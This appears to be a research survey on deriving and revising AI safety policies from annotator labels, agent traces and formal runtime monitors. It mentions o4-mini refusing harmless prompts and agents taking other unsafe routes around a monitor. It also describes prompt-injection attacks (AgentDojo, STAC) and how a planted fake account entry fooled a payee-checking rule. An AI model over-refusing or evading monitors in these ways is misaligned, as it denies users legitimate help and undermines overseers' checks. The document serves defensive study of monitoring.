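Blind spots are a harder problem. The smallest clause in the published examples covers 0.4% of texts, 20 times the share of the earlier blind spot, which covered 200 conversations in a million. Rules fitted to all texts would probably miss a blind spot that rare, so a team should fit the rules to the disagreement set instead.

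The misses are also worth reading because they may contain harms too rare for a clause or harms the list has no term for. A team that reads only the fitted rules will mostly see harms that its policy already covers, such as weapons and drugs.

### Planted rules and edited texts

Accurate rules can still rest on the wrong concepts, so Oesterling and colleagues ran a test with a known answer. They created two annotators by giving GPT-4o extra instructions, telling "Alice" to treat weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat drugs as safe. They then fitted rules to each annotator's labels and compared the concepts. Every concept found only in Alice's rules concerned drugs, and every concept found only in Bob's concerned weapons.

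This confirms that the method can detect a large difference between annotators. The test was easy, though, because each instruction removed a whole topic for which the list has many concepts. A harder test would include an exception, such as treating weapons as safe when the text is about hunting. One-sided rules could represent such an exception only indirectly.

The researchers also tested whether the concepts in the fitted rules affect annotators' labels. They gave GPT-4o an unsafe text, its concepts and the rules, and asked for a minimal edit that would change the label the rules assigned. If the annotator's label changed too, the rules had probably identified something that influenced it. The edits changed many labels from unsafe to safe, and the rules' labels matched the annotators' on most of the edited texts.

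Some edits were too drastic to be informative. One changed advice on shipping a bomb to a friend "without getting caught" to advice on shipping a gift. This removes explosives but also almost every other reason to object, so it cannot show which concept the annotator was responding to. A useful control would be an equally large edit that kept the rule's concepts.

In other cases the editor only added a disclaimer. It left instructions for a Molotov cocktail intact and added a note saying they were fictional and nobody should try them. GPT-4o, which was also the annotator, then labelled the text safe.

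Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a failure of the editor, but it also exposes a weakness in the annotator. At least in this example, GPT-4o apparently treated the text as safer because of a disclaimer. One-sided rules cannot express an exception that makes a text count as safer. A policy team that found this exception should correct the annotator and keep the exception out of the policy.

### Rules for 123 human raters

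Oesterling and colleagues took their human labels from DICES, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, which safety experts also labelled.

The concepts had to distinguish what the user did from what the chatbot did. Oesterling and colleagues therefore made a new list of 54, including "user: seeking validation or permission" and "model: changing the subject", and had a language model mark each conversation. They fitted rules to each rater's labels and to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that only the rater had. Three patterns stood out:

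- Some raters flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the chatbot replied safely, although the task was to judge only the reply.
- Some flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
- Some flagged replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The experts had labelled the published example of each pattern safe.

Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first pattern to raters misunderstanding the task. The wording of the questions may have contributed. The rating screen highlighted the last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe most of the questions as being about what "the conversation" contains, and a rater who took that literally would also judge the user's messages. Some raters may also have been careless. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast,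 but the later study's total of 43,050 labels implies that it included all 123.

The researchers also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

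Another rule appeared for college-educated raters but not for those with a high school education or less. It combines false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action and a chatbot refusing to answer. But in the conversation it matched, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which the college-educated raters may have seen as medical advice. Anyone who read only the rule would conclude that this group objects to refusals.

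Such mismatches are expected with so little data. There are more than 26,000 ways to combine up to three of the 54 concepts, so some combinations will fit a handful of the 350 conversations by chance. Two groups can also have different rules that flag the same conversations. Oesterling and colleagues checked for this by taking the conversations that only one group flagged and measuring the share that the group's unique rules covered. The share was low for some pairs of groups, often because the unique rules were another way to describe conversations that both groups flagged. A team should test a group's rule on new conversations before concluding that it reflects a difference in values.

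### What to change in the text

If raters judged the wrong part of the conversation, the policy can stay as it is. The team should reword the question, for example to "Is the chatbot's last reply harmful?", and have those raters label the conversations again.

The policy does not specify whether changing the subject is an adequate reply to a hateful claim, so it needs a new clause. The team has to decide whether a reply may ignore the claim or must also reject it.

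Borderline examples work better for follow-up questions than a general clause about questions. "What do you mean?" may be harmless, while "Which of them do you dislike most?" encourages the user to continue, and a general clause would probably treat both the same way.

Groups may still differ even when the rules are clearly worded. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules unique to underrepresented groups to those fitted to the overall majority vote, so that the combined rules flag what any group considers harmful. Most groups had rules covering conversations that the majority had passed. But the rules can only flag conversations, so every addition makes the policy stricter. A group that thinks the majority flags too much, perhaps because this blocks frank discussion of the group's own experiences, cannot add an exception.

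Rewording a policy may have less effect when the annotator is a language model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges. Explaining new slang raised their average F1 by 0.06 on prompts that contained it. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", however, the models mostly kept applying their own. GPT-4o did follow the instructions that created Alice and Bob, so models do not always ignore such changes. A team should relabel the disputed cases after each edit to see whether the new wording had any effect.

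### Asking a model for its own rules

It would be simpler to ask a model what its rules are. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, compared the answers of four models with their behaviour. For each of 45 categories of harm, every model answered five questions about when it refuses, when it complies and whether the framing of a request matters. A judge model sorted the answers into four types:

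- **Absolute:** the model always refuses.
- **Conditional:** it refuses unless a stated condition is met.
- **Adaptive:** its response also depends on framing, such as a fictional setting.
- **Opaque:** the answer is too vague to test.

Mittal then gave the models harmful requests in new conversations that didn't include their earlier answers. Most of the requests came from SORRY-Bench, which has 450 original prompts and 9,000 variations with changes such as slang, misspellings or another language. Consistency is the share of scored requests on which a model did what its stated rule predicted.

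| Model | Absolute rules, of 45 | Consistency, all rules | Consistency, absolute rules | Refused, original prompts | Refused, variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 | 0.324 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 | 0.264 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 | 0.214 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 | 0.777 | 94% | 75% |

DeepSeek's and Llama's stated rules were to refuse every request in more than three-quarters of the categories, but the models usually complied with the requests Mittal used to test those rules. The four models' stated rules were of the same type in only five categories.

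The overall scores exaggerate some differences between the models. Judging by the worked examples and violation counts, Mittal scored adaptive rules on about ten original prompts per category, but absolute rules on a much larger set that included the variations. GPT-4.1 refused the original prompts far more often, and 32 of its 45 rules were adaptive, which probably raised its overall score. The absolute-rule column is a fairer comparison.

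The score also favours models that refuse a lot. For every SORRY-Bench prompt, Mittal's method predicts a refusal whatever the type of rule, so a model that refused everything would score almost perfectly. The most consistent model, o4-mini, also refused every prompt in a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. Some of its refusals came from the cloud provider's separate content filter, but Mittal counted them as the model's own.

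Even a real inconsistency between a model's stated rule and its behaviour does not show which of the two needs to change. DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Many people would consider that post harmless, but a team that copied the stated rule into its policy would ban it.

Mittal acknowledges that the question format, which ends by asking for a one-sentence policy, could also push models towards absolute rules. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar effect in measurements of values, where how closely models' choices match the values they endorse depends strongly on whether they may give a neutral answer. Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the rules because it was supposedly external to the models under test, but it was one of the four models tested. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed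 on 86.7% of the classifications, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini.

Models do better when asked about a specific request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases. The models were right 80% to 96% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused only sometimes. Policy teams most need rules for these requests, and even a correct prediction does not give them one.

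In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of finding the weights a model uses to make choices: asking the model and inferring them from its choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character was randomly assigned weights for five features, which the models were never shown. The weights the researchers inferred from the models' new choices, using logistic regression, closely matched the assigned ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The weights the models reported correlated at only about 0.5 with the inferred weights, rising to about 0.75 after training on accurate reports.

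The experiment did not involve safety, but its results favour inferring rules from labels over relying on what a model reports. A team could still ask the model for its rules and test them as hypotheses against the labels. These rules might include exceptions that a one-sided method cannot find. In 13 of Mittal's categories, o4-mini gave no usable description of its policy. When asked about hate speech, for instance, it replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." In those categories, a team would have to infer the rules from what the model does.

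## Experiments that mine formal monitors from agent records

Agents can do harm through a series of actions that each look routine, so their rules often have to refer to the order of events. Tools that check software for errors pose a similar problem because they need a formal statement of correct behaviour, which programmers seldom write. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) proposed inferring that statement from traces of working programs, an approach they called specification mining.

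### Inferring correct use from program runs

The main example is a server program. It should open a socket (an endpoint for network connections), give it an address, listen, accept each connection, exchange data, close the connection and finally close the socket. The miner infers this order in five steps.

1. It records every call the program makes, with the values that go in and come out.
2. It links calls that share a value, such as the number that identifies one socket, and cuts the trace into small groups of linked calls.
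3. It replaces specific values with standard names, so that connections 8 and 10 look alike.
4. It learns an automaton that also records how often the traces follow each transition.
5. It removes the rarely used transitions and leaves the rest for a person to check.

On one path, the example program stops without closing the socket, which is a bug. If few runs take that path, step 5 removes it from the automaton, which a checking tool can then use to find the bug. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, describes this as taking a "vote" on what programs commonly do.

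*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes Daikon, a tool that examines a program's values rather than the order of its calls. An invariant is a property that always holds at a given point in a program, such as a list being sorted. Daikon runs the program, tests 75 kinds of property on the values it observes, and reports those that never failed, except any that could easily have held by chance.

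### When common behaviour is not correct behaviour

Both tools infer rules from what programs usually do, which may differ from what they should do. Ammons and colleagues tested their miner on 17 programs for X11, a system that manages windows on a screen. Under a copy-and-paste rule in X11's manual, a program that takes control of the selected text must supply the time of the event that prompted it to do so. The miner could not discover this rule from the full set of program traces because several programs broke it.

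The researchers then started with one program that looked correct, mined a rule from it, and checked the other 16 against the rule one at a time. An expert inspected each program that failed and decided whether to correct the rule or reject the program. The method worked and exposed real bugs, but the expert still had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces.

Daikon can also infer a rule that nobody intended. Ernst and colleagues ran it on a stack, a list that adds and removes items at one end, and it reported that no item was ever empty. The stack allows empty items, but the tests had never added one. Daikon's check for coincidence cannot catch such an error, because more runs of the same tests would strengthen the pattern.

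Rules mined from agent records can be too permissive or too strict. A mined rule will permit agents to email files without asking if they usually do so in the records, and it may forbid emailing a file outside the company if nobody in the records ever needed to.

Labels help because a trace marked unsafe can show that a rule allows too much, which correct examples alone can't do. Ammons and colleagues cite a proof by E. Mark Gold that no learner can identify every finite automaton from correct sequences alone.

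### Learning a rule about order

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use it to require approval before any destructive action:

□ ∀*a* ( destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*) )

The square means "at every moment", ∀*a* means "for every object *a*", and the diamond means "at some earlier moment". The whole formula means that whenever an agent does something destructive to an object, someone must already have approved it for that object. Because *a* appears on both sides, approval to delete one file does not cover another.

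Kekatos and colleagues wrote this formula by hand, but a program could learn a simple version from labelled traces. It could start with the template "every X must follow a Y" and try each ordered pair of actions, which gives 380 candidates for 20 kinds of action. It would then keep each candidate that holds on every safe trace and fails on every unsafe one.

| Trace | Label | Every deletion follows a listing | Every deletion follows an approval |
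|---|---|---|---|
| list, approve, delete | safe | holds | holds |
| approve, list, delete | safe | holds | holds |
| list, delete | unsafe | holds | fails |

Both candidates fit the safe traces, and only the unsafe trace shows that listing the files is not enough. A single wrong label could eliminate the right rule, so a practical learner has to tolerate some errors. It may also need several rules, since traces can be unsafe for different reasons. The number of candidates grows quickly with the length of the template, and a template with three different actions has 6,840.

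### How AutoSpec repairs a rule

AutoSpec edits rules that an expert has already written. Its library has 16 to 24 predicates for each domain, such as `submit_post_request` for code or `near_danger_zone` for a household robot.

A rule combines predicates and fires on a single event. AutoSpec classifies a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events. People label only the whole trace, so they don't have to work out which action caused the harm.

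Rules that miss an unsafe trace are too narrow, and rules that raise a false alarm are too broad. AutoSpec has two edits for each problem.

| Edit | What it does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | *A* becomes *A* AND *p* | Fewer false alarms |
| Add an exception | *A* becomes *A* AND NOT *p* | Fewer false alarms |
| Add a branch | *A* becomes *A* OR *B* | Fewer misses |
| Relax | *A* AND *p* becomes *A* | Fewer misses |

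There are too many combinations of edits and predicates to try them all. AutoSpec narrows the search with inductive logic programming (ILP), a method of learning logical rules from examples and background facts. An ILP program receives facts *B*, positive examples and negative examples, and looks for a hypothesis *H* such that

*B* and *H* together imply every positive example and no negative example.

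In AutoSpec, the facts record which predicates are true of each event. The positive examples are the unsafe traces that the current rules miss, and the negative examples are the safe traces that they wrongly flag. An existing ILP program called ILASP returns the hypothesis with the fewest predicates. AutoSpec then uses those predicates to repair the rules in a loop that computer scientists call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

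1. Run the current rules on all the traces and collect the misses and false alarms.
2. Have ILASP find predicates that separate the misses from the false alarms.
3. Build candidate edits from those predicates, including chains that narrow a rule in one place and broaden it in another.
4. Test each candidate on all the traces and pick the one with the highest F1, using precision to break ties.
5. Adopt it if it improves the score, and repeat until nothing does or the program reaches a target score or a limit on rounds.

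Step 2 uses only the rules' mistakes, so a predicate it suggests may also match many safe traces that the rules already pass. Step 4 catches such predicates. The loop can still stop at a mediocre set of rules if every available edit makes it worse, and Ma and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds the best possible set.

### Two repairs to a network rule

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces of scripts. The original rule flags every network call:

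`net_call`

In the first round, AutoSpec finds nine false alarms on scripts that use a package manager, a tool for downloading software. The predicate `is_pkg_mgr` distinguishes them from the unsafe scripts, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

`net_call` AND NOT `is_pkg_mgr`

In the second round, it finds an unsafe script that the rule misses. The script steals credentials, but it reaches the network by launching another program, so `net_call` is false. ILASP picks out two predicates that are true of this script and not of the false alarms: it reads credentials, and it contacts an external host. AutoSpec adds them as a branch:

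(`net_call` AND NOT `is_pkg_mgr`) OR (`reads_cred` AND `ext_host`)

Ma and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 after the first round. The other values in this table follow from their counts, assuming that the new branch causes no false alarms.

| Rule | Unsafe caught, of 10 | Safe flagged, of 15 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| With the exception | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
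| With the branch | 10 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Because of the exception, the first branch would miss a script that downloads a package and also uploads private photos. The second branch would miss it too, because photos aren't credentials. Annotator Policy Models forbid exceptions to prevent this kind of evasion. AutoSpec accepts exceptions whenever they improve the score, and no trace in the example exploits this one.

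Read strictly, the final rule would also miss an agent that reads credentials in one action and contacts an outside host in the next. Ma and colleagues write that the two predicates in the new branch hold at different steps of the trace, but by their definition a rule fires only when its predicates hold on the same event. A programmer could fix this with a predicate such as "has read credentials earlier in this trace". AutoSpec cannot learn the order itself, and Ma and colleagues leave temporal operators to future work.

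### AutoSpec's results

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on two collections of traces. The first has 191 traces of agents running code. The 91 unsafe traces come from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark that covers 25 kinds of risk, and GPT-5.1-Codex generated the 100 safe ones. The second has 100 traces of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe.

| Method | Code: precision | Code: recall | Code: F1 | Robots: precision | Robots: recall | Robots: F1 |
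|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The expert's rules raised 31 false alarms for code and missed two-thirds of the unsafe traces for robots. AutoSpec cut the false alarms for code to two. For robots, it caught nearly all the unsafe traces but raised four false alarms, where the expert's rules had raised none.

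Ma and colleagues report that ILP raised F1 by a factor of up to 4.8, from 0.203 to 0.980. That comparison started from a code rule that flagged nothing, which is not how anyone would normally use AutoSpec. Starting from the expert's rules for robots, ILP raised the final F1 from 0.758 to 0.933. When AutoSpec could make only one edit at a time instead of a chain of edits, its F1 for code fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

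In a separate test, AutoSpec learned rules from a random 70% of the traces. On the other 30%, which the researchers call incoming tasks, the rules had an F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots.

### Problems with the test

The incoming-task scores are the better guide, because the higher ones probably include traces that AutoSpec had already used. Ma and colleagues describe the scores in the table as coming from a held-out split, but the robot results include all 52 unsafe traces in the collection. In both domains, AutoSpec's F1 also matches its score on the traces it learned from.

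The code results have a different inconsistency. The figures for the other methods imply 38 unsafe test traces, while AutoSpec's imply 48. The difference would hardly change AutoSpec's F1, but the methods may not have been evaluated on the same test set.

The incoming-task scores come from only about 57 code traces and 30 robot traces, so missing one more unsafe robot trace would lower F1 by three to six points. Because the split was random, most of the 25 kinds of code risk probably appear on both sides of it. Ma and colleagues developed AutoSpec because agents' tools and tasks change over time, but a random split doesn't test whether the rules still work after such changes.

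The safe code traces were probably too easy to separate from the unsafe ones, because the researchers prompted GPT-5.1-Codex for harmless operations that resembled the unsafe categories but avoided triggering security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates. The expert's rules still flagged 31 safe traces, so the prompts did not fully succeed, but real users' harmless scripts routinely delete files and call outside services. The code traces also average only 1.4 events, so they hardly test harms that depend on a sequence of actions.

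The classifier compared with AutoSpec was a language model that was given only five safe and five unsafe examples, far fewer than AutoSpec learned from. Practitioners preferred AutoSpec's rules to this classifier's explanations, but a classifier trained on all the labels might have been more accurate than both the rules and the language model.

People supplied the labels, so the experiment does not show whether AutoSpec can recover what a learned safety classifier has found. If a classifier supplied the labels instead, AutoSpec would also edit the rules to fit the classifier's mistakes, unless people checked the disputed traces first.

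### Policies derived from training records

An inferred policy can also guide a model that predicts harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied guardrails in which a language model predicts the consequences of an action before an agent takes it. They gave the predictor one of three policies:

- **Full:** the rules for the current task.
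- **Training-derived:** constraints extracted from a subset of the training data.
- **Generic:** general safety advice, which they used only for household tasks.

Seven models were tested on recorded office-type workflows and household tasks. The models had to predict whether the current action or a later one would be risky, and which rule it would break.

The full policy could help the models catch more risks and identify the right rule, although it did not always give the highest accuracy. With the training-derived and generic policies, models often had high accuracy, which is easy to reach when most actions are harmless, but missed many risks, especially in household tasks. Predictions also tended to get worse for actions further in the future.

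The full policy had a built-in advantage because the benchmark's labels depend on the same rules. The comparison therefore shows what a team may lose by replacing a known policy with an inferred one. The reason to mine a policy is to catch harms that the known policy omits, and the comparison does not test whether an inferred policy would do so.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the predictions made four agents safer. When the guardrail blocked actions it predicted would be risky, all four scored 2.7 to 10.1 points higher on a 100-point safety scale in the office workflows. The agents used about six times as many tokens on average. The researchers then altered the feedback for one of the agents, Qwen3.5-27B.

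| Feedback to the agent | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanations replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Predictions reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Reversing the predictions gave the best safety score because the agent got very little done. Anyone who tests a mined rule by its effect on an agent therefore has to measure completed work as well as violations.

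### Formal rules on recorded attacks

Runtime verification means checking a program's trace against a formal rule, either as the program runs or afterwards. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing runtime verification tool. They wrote five general rules like the one above, requiring approval before an agent destroys something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings.

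The rules flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) in STAC, a benchmark whose attacks combine routine steps into something harmful. In AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). At these AgentDojo rates, if 10 of 10,000 runs were attacks, the rules would catch about seven and flag about 2,900 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

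Most of the false alarms occur because the records are incomplete. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the rules flag every risky type of action whether or not it is appropriate. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs, because users often want to move money.

A program that learns rules from the records would also fail if the records omitted approvals. Safe and unsafe deletions would both appear without a prior approval, so the program would reject the correct rule because the safe traces violate it. This is another case where the vocabulary lacks a property the rule needs.

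AgentDojo's users give one instruction at the start and have no chance to approve anything after that, so better record-keeping would not be enough. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that requires agents to ask for confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 runs include the user's permission before the agent changes something. Records from assistants that ask before acting are therefore a more promising source of rules about approval.

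When the records contained the relevant detail, a more specific rule worked better. Kekatos and colleagues wrote one that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the user's account data:

transfer(*p*) AND NOT ◆ known_payee(*p*)

Compared with flagging every transfer that lacks approval, this cut false alarms on ordinary banking runs from 44% to 24%. The share of successful attacks it caught fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 ordinary runs, so the exact reduction is uncertain.

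The researchers then tried to defeat the rule by planting a line of text that looked like an account entry and named the attacker as a past payee. This reversed the verdict on 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. After that, the planted line never worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before.

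On runs without the planted line, the two versions gave the same results. A program that learned only from such runs would have no basis for choosing the secure version. A team would need to include traces from deliberate attacks, which Ma and colleagues also suggest adding to AutoSpec's counterexamples.

### Starting from a policy, and getting the task done

Some developers start from a written policy instead of agent records. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns requirements such as "identify the customer before opening an order" into formal rules and checks each action as the model writes it. On retail and airline tasks, this raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

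In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts formal rules from policy documents. People then compare the rules with the policy clause by clause and add what is missing. Agents followed these rules in all 207 test tasks.

A program that blocks every violation should score 100%, even if its rules do not cover every harm. Any harm that the policy omits will also be missing from the formal version. A mined rule could cover such a harm, but only after someone has decided that it belongs in the policy.

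The human check is important because models often mistranslate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review ranks reliable translation among the most important open problems.

Another is enforcing safety over a whole plan instead of one action at a time. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They call this the "verifier tax" and warn that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

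Newer results suggest that enforcing rules need not reduce the number of tasks agents complete. SOTERIA checks a plan against the rules before the agent starts, and when it blocks an action, the plan shows the agent another way to continue. With SOTERIA, agents completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than with the best alternative method. Kamath and colleagues' system also slightly increased the share of tasks that agents completed within the rules, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both systems worked from complete policies, and neither study tested rules that a program had mined from records.

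## How written policies in use have been revised with the help of models

Rules inferred from labels or mined from traces are still mostly experimental. The companies that have published how they revise their policies instead start from an existing text and use a model to find where the wording fails.

### OpenAI's loop of 2023

In August 2023, OpenAI published what is probably the first clear description of such a loop. It has three steps.

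1. Policy experts write a guideline, choose a small number of examples and label them according to the guideline.
2. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts examine the differences, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and clarify the guideline where it is ambiguous. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are satisfied with the text.

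Suppose a guideline bans instructions for breaking into buildings. The experts label a question from a trainee locksmith as safe, but GPT-4 labels it unsafe, with the explanation that burglars also pick locks. The experts may then add an exception for professional training. The explanation may not reflect how GPT-4 chose the label, since models' descriptions of their own rules are often inaccurate, but the experts only need a hint about what to reword. In the next round, they can see whether the new wording changes the label.

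OpenAI said that the loop cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours. A company with too much content for GPT-4 to process could use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

The classifier comes last in this arrangement, so it is unlikely to find anything the policy omits. The examples are similarly limited, because experts will mostly choose harms they have already thought of. OpenAI hoped to overcome this and was experimenting with giving a model only a high-level description of harm, having it look for harmful content, and using the results to update policies or write new ones. That would come close to turning a classifier's finding into a rule, but OpenAI presented it as an aim and gave no example.

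Chakrabarti and colleagues later set a numerical stopping point for the loop. They had one moderation tool label content under two wordings of a policy and revised the text until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

A high score means one tool interprets two wordings the same way. The tool could still misinterpret both, and a policy that omits a whole class of harm could score perfectly. The procedure also favours rules that are easy to apply. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Without such criteria, it would be hard to write a policy on fraud or misinformation.

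Fixing one passage does not guarantee a better policy overall. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a similar revision loop for guidelines on marking diseases in medical texts. The first revision cut one kind of mistake from seven cases to one across ten documents, but the paper warns that revisions can also produce new errors.

### Changing the policy without retraining

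In October 2025, OpenAI described its next system, an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that anyone can download. The model takes a policy and a piece of content as input, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A developer can change what it flags by editing the policy, without labeling new data or retraining the model.

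This makes it practical to revise a policy while a product is in use. OpenAI says it often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. However, the reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some launches. In subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and has Safety Reasoner review only the content they select.

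Cases where the fast classifiers' results differ from Safety Reasoner's are a poor guide to gaps in the policy. There will be many of them, because the classifiers only detect that a conversation is about a topic such as biology, and most such conversations are harmless. A better policy also can't catch the harmful conversations that the classifiers miss, because those never reach Safety Reasoner.

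OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well several models apply more than one policy at once. A model gets credit for an item only if its verdict is right under every policy it was given.

Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of items entirely right, and GPT-5 Thinking got 43.2%. The table gives the scores for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard and of gpt-oss, the general model it is based on.

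| Size | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (120b) | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Smaller (20b) | 32.1% | 43.6% |

These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. If errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time under each of ten policies would be right under all ten for only about 48% of items. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so nobody can work out the accuracy per policy. On two older tests of harmful content, the models were much closer together, with F1 scores between 76% and 83%.

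### Why a classifier can still do better

In the same report, OpenAI admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but gives no figures for the comparison. It suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks.

This is surprising because the classifier is never given the policy. Its labels must contain something that helps it match the experts' verdicts and that gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't get from the policy's text. Whether a policy team has anything to write down depends on what that is.

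The policy may leave out something the experts know. For example, people who label thousands of posts about drug sales may learn which emoji sellers use as code and consistently flag posts that use them, even if nobody has added the emoji to the policy. The classifier would then have learned an unwritten rule that the team could write down. OpenAI's advice about complex risks fits this explanation, since a policy of manageable length has to leave out more of a complex subject.

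The policy may also be complete and the model may be misapplying it. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by training gpt-oss-120b further, which raised its score on the same test from 32.5% to 46.3%. Chakrabarti and colleagues found an even larger difference between models on their harassment policies, where GPT-4o caught 17% of the violations and CoPE, their much smaller model trained to follow written policies, caught 78%. *Case as Judge* (2026) adds that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change a model's verdict on the same content.

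More explicit text doesn't always solve this. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Members of those communities had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. Explicit definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions. Even if a definition allows reclaimed uses, the model still has to recognise them.

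A third possibility is that the classifier has learned the experts' labelling habits, including some that depart from the policy. For example, the experts might tend to flag any post that contains a swear word, although the policy allows swearing. If the same experts label the test data, the classifier will score higher on these posts than a model that correctly follows the policy, but that difference would not be a reason to add anything to the policy.

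Poor reading of the policies probably explains at least part of the difference, because gpt-oss-safeguard improved without any change to them. However, gpt-oss-safeguard is based on Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. That training could have taught it unwritten knowledge or habits as well as better reading.

A team with its own data could separate the three explanations. It would collect the cases where the classifier matches the expert label but the policy-reading model doesn't, then give new experts those cases and the policy, without the labels. If the new experts reach the original label using the policy, the model misapplied it. If they find a case harmful but can't find a clause that covers it, the policy has a gap. If they see no harm, the original label probably came from habit.

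### Policy text and past decisions on Bluesky

A benchmark from September 2026 compares what models can learn from a policy with what they can learn from past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the social media platform Bluesky, in four sets of 1,000:

- posts drawn at random;
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, for example as pornography, threats or rudeness;
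- posts it had not labelled but that closely resembled the labelled ones;
- posts from verified organisations, which should nearly all be safe.

Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). None of the three was a professional moderator.

The models received the policy in up to three parts. The first defines all the labels in 242 words. The second gives the principles behind the rules, and the third sets out what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so for the third part the researchers used Hive's rules. Hive is an outside service that applies six of the nine main labels automatically.

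Given only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Giving them the full policy roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. In this test, the longer policy helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Much of a rule based on a classifier's finding will therefore probably need to describe what the rule does not cover.

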